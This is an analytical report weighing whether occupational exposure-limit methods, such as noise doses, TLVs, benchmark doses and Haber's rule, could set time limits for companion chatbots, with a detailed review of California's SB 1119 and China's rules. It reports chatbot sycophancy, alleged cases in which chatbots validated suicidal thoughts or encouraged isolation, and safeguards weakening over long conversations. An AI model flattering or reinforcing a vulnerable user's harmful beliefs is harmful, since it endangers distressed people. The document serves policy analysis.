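# Could cumulative exposure limits work for emotionally engaging conversational AI?

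## Emotionally engaging chatbots and how exposure limits are set

Emotionally engaging conversational AI refers to chatbots that people turn to for company, comfort or validation. Some are companion chatbots, such as the 2017 app Replika, which companies market as friends, confidants or partners. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, which some people talk to for the same reasons. An exposure limit would cap how much contact a person has with such a chatbot, much as workplaces cap exposure to noise, solvent vapour and radiation.

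Most figures for how many people use chatbots for company count all users, whatever their purpose. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, cites the reach of two products. Microsoft's XiaoIce had talked with more than 660 million people since its launch, and Snap's My AI reached more than 150 million soon after its own. Both numbers come from the companies, and someone who once asked My AI for a recipe counts the same as someone who confides in it every night. Evidence on people who come for company is much thinner. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 59 Replika users in which 24% had wanted social support for loneliness and about half had mainly been curious. In another survey, 19 Replika users averaged two to three hours a day. These are tiny samples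 from one app, and Smith and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

Critics allege that users become emotionally dependent, relying on a chatbot for support so heavily that they are distressed when it is unavailable. They also fear displacement, where chatbot use replaces other activities, above all time with people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. Li and colleagues note that training models to be polite and helpful can also make them over-agreeable, and they add manipulation, loss of privacy and risks to minors. They describe these risks as partly reported and partly hypothesised. The benefits are also unsettled. The best evidence is for short-term relief of symptoms from therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment, and Li and colleagues caution against applying it to companion chatbots.

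California lawmakers have turned to hour limits for minors, and researchers have begun to run trials on chatbot users. Occupational health usually works in the opposite order, measuring a harm first and then deriving a limit from it. Noise limits are the clearest example, partly because the arithmetic is simple and partly because their weaknesses are well documented.

### The noise limit

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is the US research institute that recommends workplace limits. Regulators, chiefly the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), set and enforce their own. The limit in NIOSH's *Occupational Noise Exposure* (1998) is 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. The decibels are A-weighted (written dBA), meaning that the meter counts high and low pitches roughly as the human ear does. The scale is logarithmic: a rise of 3 decibels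 doubles the sound energy, because 10 × log₁₀(2) is about 3.01. NIOSH therefore halves the allowed time for every 3 decibels above 85. For a level L, the allowed time in hours is

T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3)

This gives 4 hours at 88 dBA, 2 hours at 91 and 15 minutes at 100.

Few workers spend a whole shift at one level. For each level, a hygienist divides the time the worker spent there (C) by the time allowed there (T), then adds the fractions:

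Daily dose = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

If a worker spends 4 hours at 88 dBA and 1 hour at 91 dBA, the first period uses 4/4 of the day's allowance and the second uses 1/2, so the dose is 100% + 50% = 150%. NIOSH considers a dose of 100% or more hazardous. This dose is equivalent to an eight-hour average of 86.8 dBA, which looks only slightly over the limit because the decibel scale is logarithmic.

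Time alone would be a poor guide here, because the worker's five hours would be about 20% of the allowed daily dose at 80 dBA and 500% at 94 dBA. A rule that capped hours of noisy work without measuring the noise level would treat those two days the same.

The halving rule rests on the equal-energy hypothesis, which holds that equal amounts of sound energy do equal damage to hearing, however the energy is spread over time. OSHA instead starts at 90 dBA and halves the allowed time for every 5-decibel increase, on the theory that ears partly recover during breaks. At 100 dBA, OSHA allows two hours, eight times what NIOSH allows. NIOSH also recommended the 5-decibel step in 1972, when data were scarce, but dropped it after the 3-decibel step fitted later field studies better.

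The 85-decibel limit depends on how much hearing loss counts as harm and what share of workers may suffer it, which measurement alone can't settle. The same document, *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), explains both decisions. NIOSH counted hearing loss as harm when a person's average hearing threshold was above 25 decibels across four frequencies that matter for understanding speech, a cutoff it calls the fence. It then used surveys from 1968 to 1971 in steelmaking, printing, trucking and other industries. Of more than 4,000 hearing tests, it kept 1,172, from 792 noise-exposed workers and 380 controls, after excluding several groups, including workers whose lifetime exposure it could not tie to a steady level.

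NIOSH estimated an excess risk of 8%: after 40 years at 85 dBA, 8 more workers in every 100 cross the fence for hearing impairment than would have without the noise. At OSHA's 90 dBA, the figure is 25%. NIOSH openly accepted the 8% risk when it recommended the 85 dBA limit. The estimate is uncertain, however. NIOSH's first analysis of the same surveys, which used a straight-line model and a slightly different fence, put the excess risk at 85 dBA at 16%. The surveys also included too few workers exposed to less than 85 dBA to estimate the risk precisely at those levels. Better data are hard to get because so many workers have worn hearing protectors since the early 1980s that the noise around them is no longer a reliable measure of what reaches their ears.

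### Threshold limit values

For chemicals in workplace air, the corresponding limits are threshold limit values (TLVs). ACGIH, an association of industrial hygienists, publishes them as guidelines without legal force. According to its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a TLV represents conditions under which ACGIH believes that "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed, day after day" throughout their careers without harm.

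The word "nearly" is deliberate. ACGIH warns that its values are "not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions", and it expects some workers to fall ill at or below the TLV because of age, genes, medication, an existing disease, or an earlier exposure that made them more sensitive. It also tells readers not to apply the values to uninterrupted exposure or use them to prove or disprove that a person has a disease. A chatbot limit modeled on the TLV should come with the same warnings, since most people would probably see a legal cap in minutes as the kind of fine line ACGIH says its values are not.

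A TLV is usually an eight-hour average, so exposure can stay within it and still be dangerously high for 15 minutes. For some substances, ACGIH adds a short-term limit, a higher concentration that workers may be exposed to for up to 15 minutes, no more than four times a day, with at least an hour between peaks. Fast-acting substances get a ceiling, which exposure should never exceed. The right kind of limit depends on how the substance causes harm, so a slow poison and an irritant gas need different rules even when the same person breathes both.

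Exposure limits also depend on recovery time away from the hazard. For shifts longer than eight hours, ACGIH describes a model that lowers the limit once for the longer exposure and again for the shorter recovery. ACGIH forbids using the model in reverse to justify higher limits for short exposures, such as one hour at eight times the limit followed by seven hours without exposure. The noise limit is also based on the assumption that workers spend the other 16 hours of the day, and their weekends, somewhere quieter, according to ISHN's trade-press article *Understanding noise exposure limits*. People with a chatbot on their phone can keep using it during those hours.

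### From a dose-response curve to a limit

A dose-response curve shows how the size or frequency of an effect changes with the dose. To set an exposure limit, toxicologists pick a dose on the curve, called the point of departure, and divide it by a safety margin.

*Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the older way of choosing the starting point. Experimenters give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they find no significant harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The agency then divides by uncertainty factors, usually 10 each. One factor covers differences in sensitivity among people, another covers the step from animals to humans, and a third covers the step from a short study to lifelong exposure. A fourth applies when the study has no NOAEL because even the lowest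 dose did some harm.

Suppose rats show no visible harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day in a 90-day study. Dividing that dose by 10 for differences between rats and humans, by 10 for variation among humans and by 10 for the study's short duration gives a limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day.

EPA concedes that the original choice of factors of ten seems rather arbitrary, though later analyses gave it some support. When there are good data on sensitive people, the total factor can be as low as 1, as it was for fluoride's effect on teeth. The agency calls the resulting limit a "soft" estimate whose uncertainty can span a factor of ten. Exposure somewhat above the limit makes harm more likely but not certain, and exposure below it isn't guaranteed to be safe for everyone.

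The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest dose at which a particular study failed to detect a harmful effect. A small or insensitive study therefore tends to produce a higher NOAEL, which leads to a laxer exposure limit. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, estimates that even when the study detected none, the true effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes and 5% for measured quantities.

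They prefer the benchmark dose. The analyst first decides how large a change from the background matters, say 5%, then fits curves to all the data and reads off the dose at which that change occurs. One of the standard curves is

response = a × [1 + (c − 1) × (1 − e^(−b × dose^d))]

Here a is the response with no exposure (the background), c is the maximum response as a multiple of a, and b and d set how quickly the curve climbs and its shape. If the response can at most double (c = 2), with b = 0.1 and d = 1, a dose of about 0.51 units raises it 5% above background. Because the data never determine the curve exactly, the analyst averages over several models and takes the lower end of the plausible dose range as the point of departure. Poor data widen this range and so lower the limit, the opposite of their effect with a NOAEL. The uncertainty factors apply as before.

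More and colleagues describe the method for animal experiments with chemicals, but they think it could also work in other fields if two conditions are met. The dose-response curve must be monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction, and the effect must be a defined change relative to the background. The first condition could be an obstacle for chatbots. If a little conversation eases loneliness and a lot deepens it, the curve for loneliness falls before it rises, and the standard models do not fit it.

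### Exposure time and Haber's rule

A limit also needs a rule for trading time against intensity. The chemist Fritz Haber, who studied the lethal effects of poisonous gases on animals, found that the concentration multiplied by the exposure time stayed constant for a given effect:

C × t = k

Exposure for twice as long at half the concentration does the same harm. The equal-energy rule for noise works the same way, with sound energy in place of concentration.

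Haber knew that it did not always hold. Macko, Palosaari and Whelan (2021), in *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro*, use a more general version:

C × tⁿ = k

When n is 1, this is Haber's rule. When n is 2, doubling the time cuts the harmful concentration to a quarter, so long exposure is worse than simple multiplication would suggest. When n is 0.5, doubling the time lowers it only to about 71%. As n approaches 0, harm depends almost entirely on concentration, so a limit on daily hours would give almost no protection.

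The value of n can differ greatly between substances that look equally toxic in a short test. Macko and colleagues exposed liver cells to five chemicals, each at eight concentrations, for up to 86 hours and counted the dead cells. For two of the chemicals, the concentration that killed half the cells was nearly the same at 30 hours as at 86. For the other three, it kept falling. When the fitted lines are extended to 300 days, rotenone, whose toxicity builds up over time, differs by seven orders of magnitude from the two chemicals whose toxicity depends on concentration alone. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is extrapolated from less than four days of data. The direction of the difference is more credible, and short tests at one time point would have missed it.

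Part of the explanation is whether the damage is reversible. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, on a family of insecticides, links values of n at or above 1 to molecules that bind irreversibly to their target, and values well below 1 to binding that slowly reverses. If the body clears the damage between exposures, an hour of exposure last month does not simply add to an hour today.

Scientists cited by NIOSH want the equal-energy rule for noise exposure applied only within a single day, because otherwise it would allow a lifetime's noise in a few hours. In the 1960s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that the temporary hearing loss measured two minutes after a day's noise would match the permanent loss after many years of such days. Later studies found no simple relation between the two. Temporary loss is still a useful warning, since it nearly always comes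 first, but researchers can't use it to predict the extent of permanent loss. Chatbot users' mood after one session might similarly fail to predict the effects of long-term use.

### Harm without a threshold

Most of the methods above assume that some dose is harmless. EPA justifies this for ordinary poisons by noting that many cells do the same job, so a large number must fail before an organ does. For cancer, EPA instead assumes that every dose carries some risk, because a few molecular events in a single cell can start a tumour.

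Radiation protection uses the simplest version of that second assumption, the linear no-threshold model. Extra cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

excess risk = β × dose

where β is the risk per unit of dose. Half the dose means half the extra risk, and no point on the line marks a safe place to stop. A regulator who accepts the model cannot derive a limit from a no-effect dose, because there isn't one. The limit has to come from a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and US rules have added a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even beneath it.

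On 1 July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed replacing that extra duty while keeping the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the commission kept the linear model because it saw no agreed alternative ready for use, although it admitted that risks at low doses are hard to measure. The commission objected that "reasonably achievable" had in practice come to mean "possible", at a high cost for little gain in safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found no technical or practical basis for the change.

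The two models lead to different arguments about policy. If harm begins only above a threshold, regulators can leave people below it alone. If harm rises in a straight line with exposure, every reduction helps, and the argument is over how much to spend on it. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem (a unit of collective dose) avoided as an example of a reasonable cost. Anyone setting a general limit for chatbots would have to choose one of these models or defend a third.

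### Adding exposures together

People seldom meet hazards one at a time. Cumulative risk assessment estimates the combined risk from several exposures or stressors acting on the same people. Its simplest tool is the hazard index, which divides each exposure (E) by its own limit (L) and adds the results:

Hazard index = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

A worker who breathes three solvents at 50%, 40% and 30% of their limits has an index of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. Each solvent is below its own limit, but because the total is above 1, the assessor should look more closely. The noise dose is calculated in the same way, with a fraction for each sound level instead of each solvent.

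The addition is valid only if the hazards damage the same organ in a similar way and neither amplify nor cancel one another. The index is not a probability, so a value of 1.2 does not mean 20% more illness. Each limit also includes its own uncertainty factors, so two substances at half their limits may be at quite different distances from the levels that cause harm.

ACGIH mentions the case of a worker with two jobs who is overexposed even though neither job alone exceeds the limit. Someone who splits an evening between two companion apps is in a similar position if the apps affect them in the same way. But a cumulative assessment should also include stressors such as bereavement or isolation, which have no agreed limit to use as the denominator.

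### What a limit of this kind presupposes

An exposure limit first requires a measurable dose. For noise, a worker can wear a dosimeter, a small meter that adds up sound levels over a shift. A chatbot equivalent would probably need to record more than minutes of use, because some minutes are likely to be more harmful than others.

An exposure limit also needs an endpoint, an agreed outcome by which to judge harm. NIOSH names the sound frequencies at which to test hearing and calls for a test every year. If hearing worsens by 15 decibels at any of them and a second test confirms it, the employer must act. These tests catch some of the people whom the limit fails to protect, which is important because the limit allows an 8% excess risk. For chatbots, the endpoint could be loneliness, emotional dependence or lost time with friends, and these may not all lead to the same limit.

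Setting a limit also requires a known curve linking the dose to that endpoint, at least over the range where the limit might fall. The noise surveys showed a clear relationship at 85 dBA but a less certain one at lower levels. Regulators also need to know whether effects add up, how far people recover between exposures, and whether harm appears at once or only years later. Uncertainty factors can cover some gaps in this knowledge, but regulators still need a point of departure to divide by them.

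Last, someone must be able to enforce the control. An employer can quieten a machine or move a worker to another room, and NIOSH wants such measures tried before hearing protectors. Because workers get less protection on the job than in laboratory tests, NIOSH takes 25% off the labelled protection of earmuffs, 50% off that of mouldable earplugs and 70% off that of all other earplugs. A chatbot limit would similarly have to allow for users who open a second account or switch to another app.

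## The case for limiting hours of chatbot use now

On 10 September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, which caps how long users under 18 may use a chatbot per session or per day. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Supporters backed the limits before researchers had established how harm varies with hours of use. They argue that the harm may be severe, that children cannot consent to the risk, and that a time limit is easy to apply and check.

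### Acting before the science is complete

*Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists deaths and attacks in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleges that chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, encouraged her isolation for months before she died. These cases suggest how bad the worst outcomes may be, but not how common they are or whether shorter use would have prevented any of them. The committee also cites press reports that psychiatrists have linked prolonged chatbot use to delusions in dozens of patients, though experts do not say that chatbots caused the delusions.

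*Companion chatbots* (2026), by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, concedes that nobody knows the full effects on children of turning to AI in place of people. Supporters of limits see this uncertainty as a reason to act now. They argue that if a limit proves too strict, teenagers lose some conversation and lawmakers can relax it later, but no later law can undo any harm done while lawmakers wait. Collecting data to match NIOSH's 40-year estimates of hearing loss would take until today's teenage chatbot users were in their fifties.

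TechNet, a technology trade group, gave the Assembly committee a different reason to wait. California had passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, only in 2025, and TechNet said there was no empirical record yet by which to judge it. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 and co-wrote SB 1119, saw social media as a reason not to wait. In *A Victory for Children*, the California Senate's press release on the bill's passage, he says the state is acting to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster".

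The argument depends on strict limits doing little harm. That is probably true for many teenagers, but it may not be for lonely ones. The Assembly committee itself counts company during stress, loss or illness among the benefits of companion chatbots.

Children are also in a poor position to accept the risk for themselves. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes two researchers, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to a relationship with a system so good at pleasing them, especially when the alternative is no company at all. Their doubt was about people in general, but it applies more strongly to a 13-year-old. Transparency Coalition.AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that children are more likely than adults to see chatbots as nearly human and to trust them.

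Parents could decide on a child's behalf, but the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes parents as often "outmatched" by phones that are always within reach. That is the reason to make the limit a default, which protects children even if their parents do nothing and still lets parents change it if they disagree.

An hour limit is also milder than a ban. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He feared that the bill would amount to a total ban and leave young people unprepared for a world full of AI. A time limit would let them keep using chatbots, and it would probably not affect most of them. A report by Minnesota's attorney general, cited by the Assembly privacy committee, found that about half of teenagers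 had used companion chatbots but only 11% used them daily.

The easiest argument to accept is that time limits are practical. A chatbot company's servers handle every message, so the company can work out how long a session has lasted, and an auditor can check the records. Meta has already added daily time limits to its parental controls for chatbots on Facebook and Instagram. Industry groups called the bill's ban on excessive flattery subjective and hard to apply. TechNet objected that the time limits were too uniform, but nobody argued that companies could not measure time. However, a timer is simple because it doesn't measure the intensity of use, just as a cap on hours of noisy work would not account for how loud the noise is.

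### California's defaults

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to limit a child to one hour in "a single continuous usage session" and two hours a day. From 1 July 2027, these limits will apply by default, along with settings that turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent who has linked an account to the child's can change these defaults.

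An earlier version capped a "single conversation" at one hour, which a child could have evaded by opening a new chat. The law's final wording prevents this but does not define how long a break must be before a new session begins. ACGIH, by contrast, specifies at least an hour between short peaks of chemical exposure. Operators will have to decide whether a teenager who returns after a one-minute break has started a new session.

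The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, so a child who uses up two hours on one company's app can continue on a competitor's. With apps from three companies, the legal maximum is six hours a day.

The law defines companion chatbots broadly, as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly privacy committee thinks ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can qualify. TechNet objected that the same two-hour limit would then apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. This criticism is fair, because the rule is meant to address emotional attachment but counts every minute of use the same way. The law lets parents adjust the limit, but this does not help a 17-year-old whose parents have no linked account.

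To apply limits to children, an operator has to know which users are children. From 2027, another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, will let parents enter a child's age on a phone or computer, which then sends apps an age bracket without identifying the child. Operators can use that signal or, failing that, an age determination under a separate state law. An operator that does neither must apply the child protections to all its users. Adults would then also face the one-hour and two-hour limits, and the operator could lift them only for people it actually knew to be adults.

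The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee suggested this option as an alternative to mandatory age checks. It spares a company from checking anyone's age, but it has a serious drawback for a service whose adult customers talk for hours. Operators can also bar children altogether. Those that do must publish a description of how they check ages, but they are exempt from the time limits and most of the law's other duties. Some operators may bar children because it costs least, and the law would then reduce the access it was meant to preserve.

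Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator deliberately ignored the limits for 1,000 children, the penalty could reach $15 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and a claim of emotional harm requires serious distress.

### Reminders, minor modes and a company's own cap

SB 243, the 2025 law, is less strict. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, but the user can keep talking. Under SB 1119's defaults, no child would reach the third hour, and the new law deletes the reminder. But the deletion has no delayed start, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so the state may have neither the reminder nor the new limits for the first half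 of 2027.

China also relies mainly on reminders. Five government departments jointly issued its Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). A December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a significant expansion from China's early focus on controlling content. The final rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and educational tools that don't do these things, so they probably wouldn't affect TechNet's 17-year-old.

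Accounts of the Chinese rules differ on who must get the two-hour reminders. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists a reminder after every two consecutive hours among the duties owed to users who show signs of excessive dependence. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by another law firm, lists two separate duties in Article 18. If a provider notices signs of dependence or addiction, it must display a pop-up or similarly prominent notice that the content comes from AI. The article's next sentence requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, with no condition about dependence.

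The two-hour reminder therefore appears to cover everyone. A provider that followed the narrower reading would need some way to detect dependence before starting the timer.

The Chinese rules require a "minor mode" with time limits but do not specify how many minutes to allow. Providers must identify minors and switch them to this mode. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. Fines are small compared with California's. They cannot exceed 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

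The proposed US Addictive Design Act also uses a two-hour threshold, treating longer conversations as an addictive feature. This puts the responsibility on the company, whereas a reminder leaves it to the user to stop.

In late 2025, Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day of open-ended chat, then removed open-ended chat for under-18s. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the company had faced several lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The cap lasted only weeks and was a step toward a ban, so it is poor evidence that two hours a day is safe or that the company thought it was.

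### Session limits and daily limits

The arguments for one-hour and two-hour limits are different. A session limit makes most sense if the chatbot changes during a long conversation, while a daily limit makes most sense if the user changes over weeks or months.

OpenAI supplied the main evidence for a session limit in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company explained that a chatbot might correctly refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, which after several hours can include a great deal of text from a distressed user and agreement from the chatbot. Researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, quoted by the Assembly privacy committee,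 describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot reinforces a vulnerable user's beliefs and the user's messages then draw out more reinforcement.

If this is the danger, the risk depends on how much text the conversation contains, which minutes measure only roughly. A fast typist can exchange more text in 20 minutes than a slow one does in an hour. A break helps only if the next session starts afresh. SB 1119 allows an operator to store past conversations so that users aged 16 and over can continue them later, provided that it does not use them to build lasting profiles. A 16-year-old could therefore stop after an hour and resume the same conversation the next day, with all the earlier text still in it.

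The law addresses weakening safeguards in its rules on memory. Operators that want to give users aged 16 and over persistent memory by default must first guard against "degradation" of their child safety measures, and the law mentions limits on multi-turn conversations as one way to do this. A limit on the number of turns would fit OpenAI's admission better than a limit on minutes. A turn limit would become unnecessary if engineers could keep safeguards reliable in long conversations.

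In one case on the Assembly committee's list, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a suicidal 23-year-old Texan during a four-hour conversation in July 2025. A one-hour session limit would have interrupted the conversation, but a law for minors would not have covered him. An interruption could also leave someone alone during a crisis. SB 1119's time limits make no exception for a child in crisis, although operators must separately refer such a child to help. Another California bill, AB 1988, proposed a pause based on danger instead of elapsed time. The chatbot would first urge a user in crisis to seek human support, then stop for 20 minutes if the user repeated or escalated the threat.

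The case for a daily limit holds even if the chatbot behaves well. Padilla's complaint, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, is that companion chatbots hold young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships". If a teenager has five free hours between school and bed, a two-hour limit leaves at least three for other things. This part of the case needs the least scientific evidence, since an hour with a chatbot is an hour away from something else. It is harder to know whether that hour would have gone to a friend or to television, and a daily limit protects relationships only if it would have gone to a friend.

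A timer that counts continuous use does little about this. If a break resets the count, someone in China could talk to a chatbot for 90 minutes four times a day, six hours in all, and never see a two-hour reminder. A limit based on total daily use would cover that person, but it would do less about a single conversation that goes wrong in its second hour. This is a reason to have both kinds of limit, as California does.

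### Where the numbers came from

Four committees analysed SB 1119: the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. None of their analyses gives any evidence for one hour or two. None compares children who use chatbots for 50 minutes with children who use them for 70, or cites a study of what happens after the second hour. The analyses also repeat SB 243's three-hour interval without giving a reason for it. Any original justification would have to be in the records of that 2025 bill. In less than a year, California went from a reminder at three hours to a stop at one hour, and the committees cited no new research on duration to explain the change.

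Some of the research they did cite weakens the case for time limits. The Assembly privacy committee quotes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that "even a single interaction" with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and more convinced that they were right. The study supports concern about sycophancy, but the effect may well appear within the first hour, so the study isn't evidence for a 60-minute limit.

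Advocates answer the charge that the numbers are arbitrary by arguing that speed limits and drinking ages also rest on judgement. A fixed drinking age is easier to understand and enforce than a test of each person's maturity, even though nobody suddenly becomes fit to drink on a particular birthday. TechNet would prefer each operator to tailor its safety measures through its own risk assessment, which would leave the choice of a time limit to companies that may profit from longer use.

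The reply is partly right. Any fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary for cases close to it, and NIOSH also used judgement when it settled on 85 dBA. But NIOSH had an estimate of the risk at that level and could compare it with the risk at other limits. A legislature choosing between one hour and 90 minutes of chatbot use has no such estimate, so it has to guess the size of the risk as well as decide how much to tolerate.

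A guess like this is easier to defend if someone plans to check it. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly privacy committee considered in July 2026 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised data from safety audits. The signed text omits this and sets no date for reviewing the one-hour and two-hour figures. China's rules may produce more useful data, at least for its regulators. According to City-Yuwa's translation, providers with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit safety assessments that cover users' ages and how long they use the service. Those records would show how many people a two-hour limit would affect, though not whether anyone had been harmed.

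## The case for deriving limits from dose-response data

California's legislators had to guess how much risk a second hour of chatbot use poses to a child. Researchers could instead measure harm at several levels of use and calculate a limit from the results, as NIOSH did for noise. The same data would give an estimate of the harm that remains below the limit. People who think the limit is too strict or too lax could then argue about a specific number, and they would know what kind of evidence should change it.

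No researcher appears to have published a full proposal for deriving chatbot exposure limits from dose-response data. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They drew dose-response curves for relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion or claims of lived experience. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder by set amounts, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use the different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Their dose was the strength of the behaviour, and they proposed no limit on it or on minutes of use. The case for a calculated limit therefore has to draw on occupational health and screen time research, where people have already tried to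 derive limits from dose-response curves.

### Limits read off screen-time curves

Professional bodies already recommend screen-time limits for children. *Screen Time, Unhealthy Eating Behaviors, and Associated Health Risks in Children*, a review, reports that they broadly agree on about one hour a day at ages 2 to 5 and often suggest less than two hours of recreational use for older children. Newer guidance also covers what children watch, why, and with whom.

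Some researchers have looked for a threshold in their own data. *Digital Screen Time and Mental Health Difficulties Among Preschool Children*, a survey of 21,366 parents and children in western China, puts one at about 70 minutes a day, with a confidence interval of 66 to 75. The risk climbed steeply at low levels of use and then flattened, so 70 minutes seems to mark the point where it stopped climbing quickly. A child held to 70 minutes would already have run much of the extra risk, which makes the figure less useful to a legislator than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether screens caused the difficulties or whether parents gave more screen time to children who already had them.

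The threshold also depends on the outcome measured. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Short-Video Viewing and Young Adult Health*, the dose-response curve bent at about 3.2 hours a day for poor sleep and at 4 hours for dry eyes. The researchers warned against using either figure as a cut-off, partly because only 17 participants watched for more than six hours. The threshold also varies with what people do on screen. *Associations of time spent on different types of digital media*, a Swedish study of adolescents, offers its results as guidance on thresholds. Links with poor health began to appear at four to five hours a day of films, series and clips, while digital schoolwork showed no significant link below six hours.

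A dose-response curve can be used to set a limit even if it has no clear threshold. *Dose–Response Associations Between Screen-Based Digital Media Use and Anxiety in Children* pooled data from seven studies and found no clear threshold. Compared with no screen use, the odds of anxiety were 5% higher at one hour a day, 25% higher at three and 60% higher at five. The benchmark-dose method bases the limit on how large an increase is considered tolerable, so tolerating a 5% increase would give a limit of one hour a day, and tolerating 25% would give three. Deriving either limit this way requires assuming that the screens caused the anxiety.

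Reusing these curves for chatbots until better ones exist would have a precedent in toxicology. Of the 414 threshold limit values that ACGIH had set by 1968, 101 came from analogy with another chemical, according to Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011), in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*. However, the analogy between screen time and chatbots is weak for the features that cause the most worry, because a television does not respond to a child or remember what the child said the day before.

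### Working out a limit for a chatbot

Before collecting any data, someone has to choose the endpoint. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) suggests three candidates: emotional dependence, problematic use and time spent socialising. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and how sad people felt when their conversations ended. In their study, relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder at parting but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after a month. A panel might therefore want a limit if it counted sadness at parting as harm, but see no need for one if it considered only depression.

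Occupational limits often guard against mild effects. Paustenbach and colleagues report that about 40% of the 1968 limits were based on irritation and nine on smell. A panel setting limits for chatbots could likewise decide that sadness at parting is enough to justify a limit, but it would have to state that choice because the limit's value depends on which effect it is meant to prevent.

Invented figures make the remaining steps easier to follow. Suppose researchers randomly assign adults to 0, 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes a day with a companion chatbot for eight weeks. The endpoint is a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which people without the chatbot average 40. The panel decides that a rise of 5%, or 2 points, counts as harm.

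The analyst then fits a curve. The standard toxicological one has a background a of 40, and suppose that loneliness can rise by at most half (c = 1.5), with b = 0.00117 and d = 1. Average loneliness reaches 42 at a dose of 90 minutes:

40 × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.00117 × 90))] ≈ 42

Because the data are noisy, the true benchmark dose could plausibly be between 60 and 130 minutes a day. The analyst takes the cautious end, 60 minutes, as the point of departure.

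Next come the uncertainty factors. The experiment used people, so the factor for moving from animals to humans drops out. Some users will be more sensitive than the average volunteer, and the default factor for that is 10:

60 ÷ 10 = 6 minutes a day

Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use, and the default for a short study is another 10:

6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds a day

The panel would need to revise any limit it set. ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2024) describes this process for chemicals. An author writes up the evidence, a subcommittee reviews it, and the full committee votes on whether to publish the value as a Notice of Intended Change. After at least one public comment period, the committee can adopt the value, change it, hold it for more comment or withdraw it.

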